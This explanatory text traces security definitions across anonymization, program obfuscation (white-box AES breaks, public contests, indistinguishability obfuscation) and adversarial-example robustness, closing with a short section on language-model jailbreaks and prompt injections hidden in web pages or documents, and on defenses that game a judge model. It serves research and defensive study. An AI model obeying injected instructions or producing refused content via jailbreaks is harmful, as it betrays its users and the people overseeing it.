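A release that fails a test may still count as anonymous if the data holder can show that nobody likely to obtain the data could identify anyone in it. In one of the board's examples, a research institute keeps a table that gives each patient's diagnosis, sex, birth year and shortened postcode. A friend who knew those details, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link a row to the patient. The institute stores the table securely and concludes that, even if it leaked, it would be extremely unlikely to reach anyone who knows which patients are in it.

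That reasoning depends on a guess about what attackers know, which was k-anonymity's weakness from the start. The board does limit what data holders can assume. It lists hackers, rogue employees and neighbors among the possible attackers, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It treats contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, and considers a dataset anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. The board also expects AI agents to make attacks easier, and advises data holders to reassess the risk periodically. A hospital that published a table openly could not choose who read it, so k-anonymity alone would rarely be enough.

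### A crowd of a thousand

The European Commission adopted a rule much like k-anonymity on 16 July 2026. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with rival search engines after anonymizing it. The Commission found that Google's first offer removed at least 90 percent of unique queries, and it brought in the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines to help design a better method. According to *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026), the resulting method requires Google to remove the searcher's identity, delete searches that contain rare words, and make locations vaguer until at least 1,000 signed-in users share the record's region, device and language.

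A thousand people is a much larger group than the five in the edX data, but its members share only those three attributes. A search made entirely of common words can still be unusual as a whole, and the links a person clicked can make it more so. The privacy board raised this problem before the Commission decided. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called the click data "highly unique" and suggested adding noise. Published accounts of the final order do not mention added noise. The board's chair, Talus (2026), wrote in its letter that contracts with Google's rivals should deal only with the risk that remains after technical measures, and that the overall risk must be insignificant.

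Rijo also reports that the Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock finds the letter more lenient than the draft guidelines that followed two months later. The board warned in the letter that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. Google has appealed, objecting that the order would make it share private searches "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Google also has a commercial reason to keep the data from its rivals, who could start receiving it in early 2027.

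## Program obfuscation, 1997 to 2026

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it works as before but is very hard to understand. Software companies use it to hide algorithms, encryption keys and copy protection from customers, who have the whole program on their own machines. The original concern is that someone who holds a program will extract a secret from it. Engineers first scored how complicated the rewritten code looked, which had little to do with whether the secret was safe. Cryptographers started with an ideal that proved impossible, then turned to a weaker definition that at first seemed to protect nothing.

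### Scoring how confusing the code looks

In the 1990s developers began distributing programs in Java, whose compiled files keep nearly all the information in the source code. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (1997), Collberg, Thomborson and Low considered a small developer, Alice, whose larger rival, Bob, decompiles her program to copy its best algorithm. They catalogued ways to make Bob's work harder. An obfuscator can rename every variable, break up procedures and recombine the pieces, or translate part of the program into an invented machine language and include an interpreter for it. It can also add conditions whose outcomes are fixed in advance but which Bob has to work out. In one example, a loop is given the extra condition that x²(x+1)² must be divisible by 4. This is always true, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the loop runs as it did before.

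Collberg and colleagues rated each transformation on its potency, resilience and cost. Potency is meant to measure how much a transformation confuses a human reader. If E is a standard complexity score for code, such as its length or its number of conditions, turning program P into P′ has potency E(P′)/E(P) − 1. A transformation that takes a program from 10 conditions to 30 has a potency of 2. Cost is the extra time and memory the new program needs. A year later they added stealth, which is how well the new code blends in with the old.

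Potency is easy to inflate. Adding the line "if (5==2)" raises the number of conditions, but a simple tool can delete the line. Resilience therefore measures the work needed to write and run a program that undoes the transformation, on a scale from "trivial" to "one-way". Renaming variables counts as one-way because the original names are gone.

In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) objects that neither potency nor resilience depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for a key doesn't have to understand the program or restore its original form, and attackers often work around a protection without undoing it. Resilience also counts the effort of writing an attack tool, but once someone publishes the tool, nobody else has to write it. Even the one-way rating has become less reliable, because machine learning can now suggest variable names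 good enough to help a reader.

Jscrambler, which sells an obfuscator, still uses these measures. Its documentation cites Collberg's paper and rates each transformation as none, low, medium or high on potency, resilience and cost. It calculates potency from software complexity metrics, so a customer can see how much more complicated the code will look but not how long a secret in it is likely to last.

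*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 572 papers on obfuscation and ways of defeating it. De Sutter, a co-author, reports that researchers measured a protection's overhead much more often than its strength, and potency much more often than resilience. Only 20 of the papers included experiments with people, although potency is meant to measure how much a protection confuses them.

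Collberg and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough time and determination will always succeed. Practitioners today aim only to make an attack cost more than it earns, and a delay can be worth paying for. But complexity scores don't measure the delay either, because an attacker can extract the secret from a high-scoring program with little effort. Encryption software is the clearest test of this, since an attacker either has the key or doesn't.

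### Hiding a key in lookup tables

A film or music player that decrypts what it plays has to contain a key, and a customer with a debugger can read the key from memory as the player runs. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002), Chow, Eisen and colleagues at Cloakware, a Canadian software company, proposed a way to hide the key. They accepted that a customer could always use the player itself to decrypt films, but worried that one customer would extract the key and publish it, letting people everywhere bypass the protection. Their threat model, which they called the white-box attack context, lets the attacker read and alter every part of the program while it runs.

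Chow and colleagues applied the method to AES, a standard cipher. AES repeatedly combines a byte of data x with a byte of key k and looks up the result in a public substitution table S. They merged both steps into one table, T(x) = S(x ⊕ k), where ⊕ flips the bits of x wherever k has a 1. This table alone does not hide the key, because an attacker can look up T(0), which equals S(k), and then find k by using S in reverse.

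They therefore scrambled the output of each table with a secret random permutation, and built the next table to unscramble its input before performing its step of the computation. The permutations cancel when the program runs the tables in order, but each table by itself looks random. The finished program makes 3,104 lookups in 770,048 bytes of tables, while an ordinary version of AES takes about 300 operations and 4,352 bytes.

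Chow and colleagues judged a table's protection by counting how many combinations of hidden parts could have produced it. They called this number the table's ambiguity and compared it to the number of possible keys in a cipher. The ambiguity was about 2⁵⁴⁶ for one type of table and about 2⁴⁸ for the weakest type. They warned that a high count offers little protection if an attacker can find a shortcut, which is also why a letter-substitution cipher is insecure despite having 26! possible keys.

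Two years later, a team at France Télécom found a shortcut. In *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005) agreed that it seemed hard to learn anything about the key from single tables, so they studied all the tables for one round of AES together, as a box with four input bytes and four output bytes. If the attacker fixes three of the input bytes and varies the fourth, x, an output byte has the form Q(u(x) ⊕ b), where Q is the secret scrambling of the output, u contains the key and the scrambling of the input, and b depends only on the three fixed bytes.

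Changing one of the fixed bytes replaces b with another value, c. The attacker now has two functions, and can apply the inverse of the second and then the first. This cancels u and turns any value y into Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ b ⊕ c). By trying all the values of the fixed byte, the attacker collects 256 functions of this kind, which are enough to work out Q except for a simple linear part. The attacker finds that part using the published structure of AES, and can recover the whole key from three consecutive rounds in fewer than 2³⁰ steps.

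Chow and colleagues had estimated that 2⁴⁸ steps would take about three days on a computer of the time. At the same speed, 2³⁰ steps would take about a second, although the steps of a real attack are slower. They had promised protection only for a limited period, and they expected that giving each copy different random tables would defeat ready-made attacks. But this attack works on any copy built their way, so once someone has written the attack program, a new copy is safe only for as long as the program takes to run.

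The ambiguity count was a hollow measure. Real programs had very high counts, yet an attacker could still extract and publish the key, which was the original concern. The tables also failed in the same way as the two hospitals' anonymized lists, because each was uninformative alone but combining them revealed the secret.

In 2009 Xiao and Lai published a new design that they said would resist the 2004 attack, but De Mulder, Roelse and colleagues (2012) broke it too.

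### Public contests

Companies kept selling white-box products based on their own secret designs, so outsiders could not judge them. In 2017 a group of cryptographers opened a public contest. According to WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), developers post the code of a program with a hidden key, and anyone may try to extract the key. Neither side has to reveal its methods or its name. There have been four contests.

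| Year | Algorithm | Programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | attackers broke all of them, 86 percent in less than a day; the strongest lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | three survived the contest, but researchers broke them afterwards |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | attackers broke all of them, each within 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | attackers broke all of them; the strongest lasted almost five days |

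Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) used a new technique to break the three programs left unbroken in 2019. The final scoreboard published by WhibOx (2024) shows that the leading attackers, mostly from Germany's federal office for information security, broke 46 of the 47 programs. The remaining one was probably their own, which the rules barred them from attacking.

The attackers in the 2021 contest did not need to understand much. ECDSA signs each message with a secret key and a secret random number called a nonce. Anyone who learns the nonce behind a signature can calculate the key, and so can anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same nonce. The attacker controls the machine that runs a white-box program and can make every random draw come out the same, so the program has to compute its nonce from the message.

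*ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the most successful attacking team automated its work. The team had each program sign up to 32,896 chosen inputs and looked for a repeated nonce, which broke 60 percent of the programs. Searching for subtler patterns in the nonces broke 72 percent. In 32 percent, the team found the key, or a value that revealed it, by recording what the program passed to a standard arithmetic library. Another attack makes the program sign the same message twice, disturbs the second run, and calculates the key from the difference between the signatures. None of these attacks requires reading the code, so making the code confusing does little to prevent them.

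Many of these programs failed because they generated nonces badly, an implementation fault that is little evidence against a careful design. The AES contests are better evidence, because AES doesn't use nonces and the programs were broken anyway. Commercial products might be stronger than contest entries, and some companies replace them often enough to limit the damage from a break. But their designs are secret, so customers have little evidence that they are stronger. Contestants also kept their designs secret, and their programs were still broken.

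### The virtual black box

Before Chow and colleagues published their scheme, theorists had shown that the strongest kind of obfuscation, called virtual black-box obfuscation, is impossible. The proof was first presented in 2001 and appears in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010). An obfuscated program meets this ideal if having it is no more useful than being able to run the original on a locked machine, where you choose the inputs and see only the outputs.

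Formally, let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P, and let A be any efficient attacker who reads O(P) and answers a yes-or-no question about it. There must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P on inputs of its choice, and that says "yes" almost as often:

|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S with access to P = yes]| is negligible.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested that scrambling the program for a secret-key cipher might produce a public-key cipher. Anyone could use the scrambled program to encrypt, but only the owner of the key could decrypt. Virtual black-box obfuscation would make this possible, since nobody could get the key out of the program.

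The impossibility proof uses two programs, C and D, that contain the same two secret, random 128-bit strings, α and β. Program C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 for every other input. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 if it isn't.

Someone who has obfuscated versions of both programs can feed C to D, and D will output 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because an obfuscated program must still do what the original did. Someone who can run the programs but not see their code would have to guess α to get anything but 0 from C. They can't feed C to D, and they can't write another program that makes D output 1 without knowing α and β. They therefore can't distinguish C from a program Z that always outputs 0. Someone with the code can, because D outputs 1 for C and almost certainly 0 for Z, so the obfuscated code reveals something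 that running the programs does not.

Barak and colleagues showed that a single program can have this problem by joining C and D into one program, with a switch that selects which one runs. The attacker splits the obfuscated program into its two halves and feeds the first to the second. This can fail if programs accept only inputs of a fixed length, because obfuscation may make the first half too long for the second to accept. Barak and colleagues solved this with a version of D that can test a program too long to be its input.

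They admit that their example is somewhat contrived and that nobody would want to sell such a program. But a method that worked for all programs would have to work for this one, so no such method exists. They also built an encryption scheme that meets the usual definition of security, but anyone can calculate its key from any program that encrypts with that key. Diffie and Hellman's idea therefore can't work for every secret-key cipher.

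The proof does not rule out obfuscating particular programs. A password checker, for example, can store a scrambled value that is hard to turn back into the password, and compare it with the scrambled version of whatever the user types. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers have proved that programs like this can meet the virtual black-box definition. Chow and colleagues knew about the impossibility proof and asked whether it applied to widely used ciphers. Nobody could tell them, so they settled for a box that was "a usefully dark shade of gray". They weakened the goal without defining the new one, since they never specified which information the box would hide, or from whom.

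### A definition that seemed to promise nothing

Barak and colleagues also suggested weaker definitions that their proof did not rule out, including indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator satisfies iO if no efficient attacker can tell apart the obfuscated versions of any two programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input.

The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) has no obvious connection to keeping secrets. If a company obfuscates a program that contains a key, iO guarantees only that the result looks like an obfuscation of any other program that does the same thing. If every such program exposes the key, the obfuscated program may expose it too.

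Barak and colleagues described a very slow obfuscator that satisfies iO perfectly. It searches through all programs in a fixed order and outputs the smallest one that does the same job as the original. It gives the same output for any two programs that do the same job, so nobody can tell which one went in. But that output is the shortest possible version of the program, which may be much easier to understand than the original. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that this can reveal a great deal of information. A skeptic in 2001 would have had good reason to suspect that iO offered little protection.

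In 2007, Goldwasser and Rothblum gave a reason to take iO seriously. They defined a best-possible obfuscator as one whose output leaks only what every other program of similar size with the same behavior also leaks. They proved that any efficient obfuscator that satisfies iO is best-possible.

Suppose you can learn some fact from the obfuscated version of program P, and let R be any other program of the same size that does the same thing. Someone who has R can run the obfuscator on it. iO guarantees that the result is indistinguishable from the obfuscated version of P, so they can learn the same fact from R. This argument doesn't apply to the slow obfuscator, because nobody could run it on R in a reasonable time.

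If some version of a program hides a secret, an iO obfuscator hides it too, provided the programmer first pads the original to that version's length. This holds even if nobody knows what that version looks like. Goldwasser and Rothblum acknowledge that this gives no absolute guarantee about what stays hidden, because if no version of the program can hide a key, the best possible version can't either. A vendor who claimed that iO hides every secret in a program would therefore be overstating what it does.

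They also showed that iO has to rely on limits to the attacker's computing power. An efficient obfuscator whose outputs were indistinguishable even to an attacker with unlimited computing power would imply results in complexity theory that most researchers think are false. Semantic security likewise weakens perfect secrecy by assuming that the attacker's computing power is limited.

### What iO turned out to be good for

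For more than a decade nobody knew how to build an efficient obfuscator that satisfied iO for all programs. In 2013 Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and four colleagues published the first candidate. The same year, two of those colleagues, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters, showed how to use iO to protect secrets. They designed a program so that its owner could remove the secret that matters without changing what the program does.

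They used it to turn secret-key encryption into public-key encryption, much as Diffie and Hellman had hoped. The receiver has a secret key K and publishes an obfuscated program. To send one bit m, the sender picks a random 128-bit number r and runs the program on m and r. The program stretches r into a 256-bit string t that looks random. It then uses K and t to compute a random-looking bit F(K, t), flips m if that bit is 1, and outputs the result with t. The receiver knows K, so they can compute F(K, t) and recover m.

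Suppose an eavesdropper wants to read one ciphertext. If t looks random, the eavesdropper won't notice if we replace it with a truly random 256-bit string. The program can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so it almost certainly never produces this one and never uses the value of F for it. We could therefore give the program a "punctured" key that works for every other string and reveals nothing about F for this one, and the program would behave exactly as before. By iO, the eavesdropper can't tell the program with the punctured key from the real one. Since the punctured version can't help them find m, the real one can't either.

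The proof shows that a specific secret stays hidden, even though the definition it relies on doesn't mention secrets. It works because the program was designed to make the proof possible, and it would fail for an ordinary program containing an AES key. Sahai and Waters used similar designs for several other tasks, including encryption that lets a sender under pressure give a false but convincing account of what they sent. Other cryptographers soon found many more uses for the definition, which few of them had expected because it had seemed to guarantee so little.

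### Building an obfuscator

The 2013 candidate relied on multilinear maps, a new way of encoding numbers. Anyone can add and multiply the encoded numbers a limited number of times and check whether the result is zero, but should learn nothing else about them. The known maps revealed more than they should. In 2015 Jung Hee Cheon and colleagues broke one of the main ones, using extra information that leaked whenever a result was zero. In 2016 Eric Miles, Sahai and Mark Zhandry attacked several obfuscators built on another map. They found two programs that do the same thing but whose obfuscated versions an attacker can tell apart, which iO forbids.

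White-box AES had gone through a similar series of designs and breaks. The white-box programs had high ambiguity counts both before and after attackers extracted their keys, so designers could not use the count to detect a flaw. Researchers who broke an iO candidate, by contrast, also showed that it did not satisfy the definition. The attacks by Miles and colleagues were therefore no evidence that iO protects too little.

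In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai announced a construction that does not need multilinear maps, and they published it in 2021. They proved that it satisfies iO if four mathematical problems are hard enough. Two involve solving linear equations that contain random errors. The third concerns bilinear maps, which allow only one multiplication of hidden values and which cryptographers had used for about twenty years. The fourth is to distinguish true randomness from the output of a generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Researchers had studied all four kinds of problem before anyone used them for obfuscation, so these problems are a much safer basis than the early multilinear maps.

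In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai removed one of the two noisy-equation problems from the list. In 2024, Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the simple generator with another variant of the noisy-equation problem. These constructions still use bilinear maps, which a large quantum computer could break. As with encryption, if one of these problems proves easy, the flaw will be in the construction, not the definition.

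Known iO constructions are still far too slow to protect ordinary software. Kochberger and colleagues left cryptographic obfuscation out of their survey for this reason, and in 2025 De Sutter still judged it far from ready for general use. That year Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi proposed Diamond iO, a simpler design that replaces one of the most computationally demanding steps with matrix operations. Its proof relies on newer assumptions, including a version of evasive LWE. Other researchers have found counterexamples to several versions of that assumption.

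iO therefore has a weaker practical record than semantic security or differential privacy, since no widely used product depends on it and attackers have had little reason to try. The case for it rests on proofs. A company that wants to hide a key in a film player today still has to use the heuristic methods, with no sound way of measuring how long they will last.

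## Robustness to adversarial examples, 2013 to 2026

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a leading image classifier mislabel photographs by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model fail. The original concern was that attackers could use such inputs against working systems, for instance to get a banned picture past a filter. To study this, researchers defined robustness as giving the right answer under every small enough change. Many defenses then scored well only because they stopped the test from working. Others did resist small changes, but attackers can also make large ones.

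### Measuring the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier f labels correctly whatever an attacker does to them, as long as the change is no larger than a limit ε. An image x with true label y counts only if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i,

where δᵢ is the change to the i-th color value. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with ε set to 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by at most 8.

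A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and 17 choices for each give about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions, too many to check. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result can be too high, because a stronger attack might have succeeded where this one failed, but it can never be too low.

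Most attacks follow the gradient. A model's loss, L, is a number that rises as its answer gets worse, and the gradient ∇L gives the effect on L of a small increase in each color value. The attack moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any total change larger than ε, and repeats:

x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇L)).

A gradient-based attack works only if the gradient points toward images that fool the model. In gradient masking, a defense makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, so the attack fails even though such images still exist close to the original.

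### Defenses that disabled the test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The designers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defenses were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits the designers had set.

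One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because such a tiny change has no effect, the gradient doesn't show an attacker how to alter the image. But a value just below 0.7 needs only a slight increase to flip a digit. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense to get the model's answer, and replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation only when they calculated the gradient. This reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 50 percent to zero.

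Other defenses used randomness. One resized and padded each image at random, and its designers called an attack on all the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated it by averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices. The table shows four of the defeated defenses. Their designers used different images and limits, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defense | What it does | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
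|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns color values into rows of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image toward a more typical one | 46% | 9% |

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The better known, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, generates new examples throughout training and kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding seemed to raise this to 80 percent, but accuracy fell to 30 percent under the new attack, so the encoding had made the model less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined model against a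 weak attack, and it learned to resist only that attack.

The designers' own results showed signs of a problem. An attacker who can see inside a model should do at least as well as one who can't, yet the combined defense was 80 percent accurate against an attack that used its gradients and only 67 percent accurate against images that the designers had prepared on a different model. Athalye and colleagues list similar checks, such as whether a larger ε makes attacks more successful and whether an attacker who may change the image without limit always succeeds.

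They also recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Designers increasingly followed this advice, from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defenses they selected from leading conferences, in most cases to that of a model without the defense. They used only known techniques. The defenses' designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own. The designers of twelve of the defenses agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply.

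These failures are best described as gaming, although nothing suggests that the designers wanted to mislead anyone. Some designers disrupted the gradient by accident. Others did it on purpose and took the failure of gradient attacks as a sign of safety. The true robust accuracy of a thermometer-encoded model had been close to zero all along, so the definition was not at fault.

### Standardized tests and the scores in 2026

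A good adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this conclusion with AI agents. One agent broke 75 percent of defenses written as exercises but only 13 percent of published ones. Another broke 54 percent of the exercises and 21 percent of the published defenses. These figures date from March 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

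The public leaderboard RobustBench instead gives every model the same test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The leaderboard's organizers accept that adaptive tests can't be standardized, but argue that a fixed test is accurate in most cases if they restrict which models may enter, for example by excluding those whose gradients are zero. If someone finds a better attack on a listed model, the organizers will publish the lower score.

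AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of a defense that masks gradients. One example is "Ensemble everything everywhere" (2024), which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network using an unusual voting rule. It needs no adversarial training. The paper also reported as encouraging that following the gradient from a blank image toward "cat" produced cat-like features, as often happens with robust models.

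Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the defense on 100 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 62 percent, and running a gradient attack for more steps reduced it to 54 percent. They then made attack images using a copy of the model with a plain average in place of the voting rule, which reduced accuracy to 33 percent. Averaging over the randomness and some further tuning brought it down to 11 percent, so the cat-like pictures, though genuine, were not evidence of robustness.

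Attacks can also contain errors. An earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that let the changes to the images grow to ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found it. Zhang and colleagues then saved the altered images and used a separate program to check them against the original defense. In the corrected evaluation, the defense still had little robustness.

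The record score on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly, from about 71 percent in 2023 to 73.71 percent in 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) then raised it to 75.28 percent by adding a processing step to the same model. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed that score as the highest among 98 models. Zhang and colleagues observe that, except for adversarial training, all defenses supported only by experiments have eventually failed. The models in Bunzel's comparison use adversarial training, so their scores are more trustworthy than most of those from 2018.

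Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The top model labels 93.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best model of any kind. The gap averages 12 points across all 98 models, or about 8 if each is compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness rarely give this comparison, so a company can't tell how much accuracy it would lose by using a defense.

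### Attackers who make large changes

Gilmer and colleagues argue that even a model that scored 100 percent on robustness would do little to stop real attackers, who have no reason to keep their changes small. By 2018, more than fifty papers had used the rule that attackers may make only small changes to an input, many of them citing security as the reason. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need a change that nobody could notice, and did not find a convincing example.

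People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, and their viewers tolerate the changes. Spammers compose images from scratch, so there is no original for their images to resemble. The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which would work in any light and from any angle. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind.

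An attacker may not need to alter an image and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. At the rates Bunzel gives, the most robust CIFAR-10 model would misclassify about one unaltered image in 16, compared with about one in 200 for the best ordinary model.

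Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagreed with part of this in a separate passage. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. Small changes produce errors of this kind. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should therefore depend on how often attackers are present. By the paper's calculation, one defended model is worth its loss of accuracy only if attackers using small changes are present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

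Goodfellow is right that errors an attacker can produce on demand are more dangerous than random ones, but large changes to an image can produce them too. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defense for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Madry and colleagues had trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. When Gilmer and colleagues altered the background without limit but left the digit alone, the model's accuracy fell to zero, though people could still read every digit. Drawing a line across the image at random also caused errors, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

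### What a certificate proves

Some researchers avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change within the limit will alter the model's answer for a given image. Such a proof is called a certificate. For example, a classifier might multiply each color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight wᵢ, add up the results, and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. Changing every value by at most ε can move the total by at most ε × Σ|wᵢ|. If the sizes of the weights add up to 50 and ε is 8/255, the total can move by at most about 1.57, so an image with a total of 2 is certain to remain a "cat".

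For a deep network, a program carries limits like this from layer to layer. They become looser along the way, so the program may fail to certify an image that no attack could actually change. Randomized smoothing avoids this by adding random noise to perhaps a thousand copies of the image and taking the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer comes up with probability p. Then no change shorter than

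σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The thousand copies give only an estimate of p, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

Gradient masking can't inflate a certificate, because the proof covers every possible attack within the limit. But the limit can be very tight. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 it is 0.58, while changing one color value of one pixel from 0 to 1 is already a change of length 1. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but for most images it is a large change by any of these measures. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack", which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to defeat certified defenses. An attack on a valid certificate has to make changes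 larger than the limit. If the attacker reaches an image that the model confidently misclassifies, the model may certify the wrong answer, because a certificate proves only that changes within the limit won't alter the answer.

A classifier can be wrong to keep the same label if a change alters what the image shows. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.5), they can turn any image into the same plain gray square. No classifier can be certified as robust at that limit for both a cat image and a ship image, because it would have to give the gray square both labels. Researchers use much smaller limits and usually assume that changes within them don't affect the correct label.

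Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this assumption often fails even at 8/255. Their model, which held the record of 73.71 percent, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid because the labeled object was no longer recognizable. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the image now clearly showed something else.

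The standard test marks a model wrong for reporting what people see in an invalid image. If a picture of a horse has been changed so much that people no longer see a horse, the model must still answer "horse" to be marked correct. Leaving out the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.5 percent and the estimated human score from 90.5 to 96.5 percent. The human figures are rough, since they come from three people on the research team and assume that those people would have labeled all the other images correctly. Invalid images account for only a small part of the model's errors, and it still scores well below people when they are left out.

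Larger models alone are unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes and projected that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. They estimated that matching human accuracy with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

### Small changes as a first case

Researchers still have good reasons to study small changes. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails on small changes isn't secure against that attacker either. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe small-change robustness as necessary but not sufficient. It also gives researchers a clear number to compare. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy, who proposed the measure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial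 Examples*, treated it as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

Researchers also study robustness for reasons other than security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that tiny changes, which people hardly notice, can make a model with superhuman accuracy do no better than guessing. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not. RobustBench lists studies that used robust models for purposes such as making a model's decisions easier to interpret or adapting it to new tasks. Some of those studies also report better resistance to kinds of change not used in training.

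The argument that small changes come first is sound, but there is less support for the hope that solving them would solve the rest. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the best methods essentially trained models to do well on the measure itself and did not seem to help against other attacks, an instance of Goodhart's law. The MNIST model was a clear example. Rando and colleagues still describe even the toy problem as largely unsolved.

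Meeting the definition of small-change robustness does not make a model secure. The MNIST model came close enough to meeting it that nobody could break the model using only the small changes the definition allows, yet anyone with a drawing program could fool it. No model fully meets the definition on CIFAR-10, so it has not been possible to test whether it would fail in the same way there. The people who introduced the definition called it a toy problem, so the fault lies mainly with the later papers that presented it as protection against real attackers.

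### Defenses for language models

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Developers worry about jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, in which someone else hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Rando and colleagues point out that neither problem has an obvious counterpart to ε, since a model should never produce dangerous content, whatever the input. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the output. A defense that filters output much as the judge does can then score almost perfectly while letting through whatever harmful content the judge misses.

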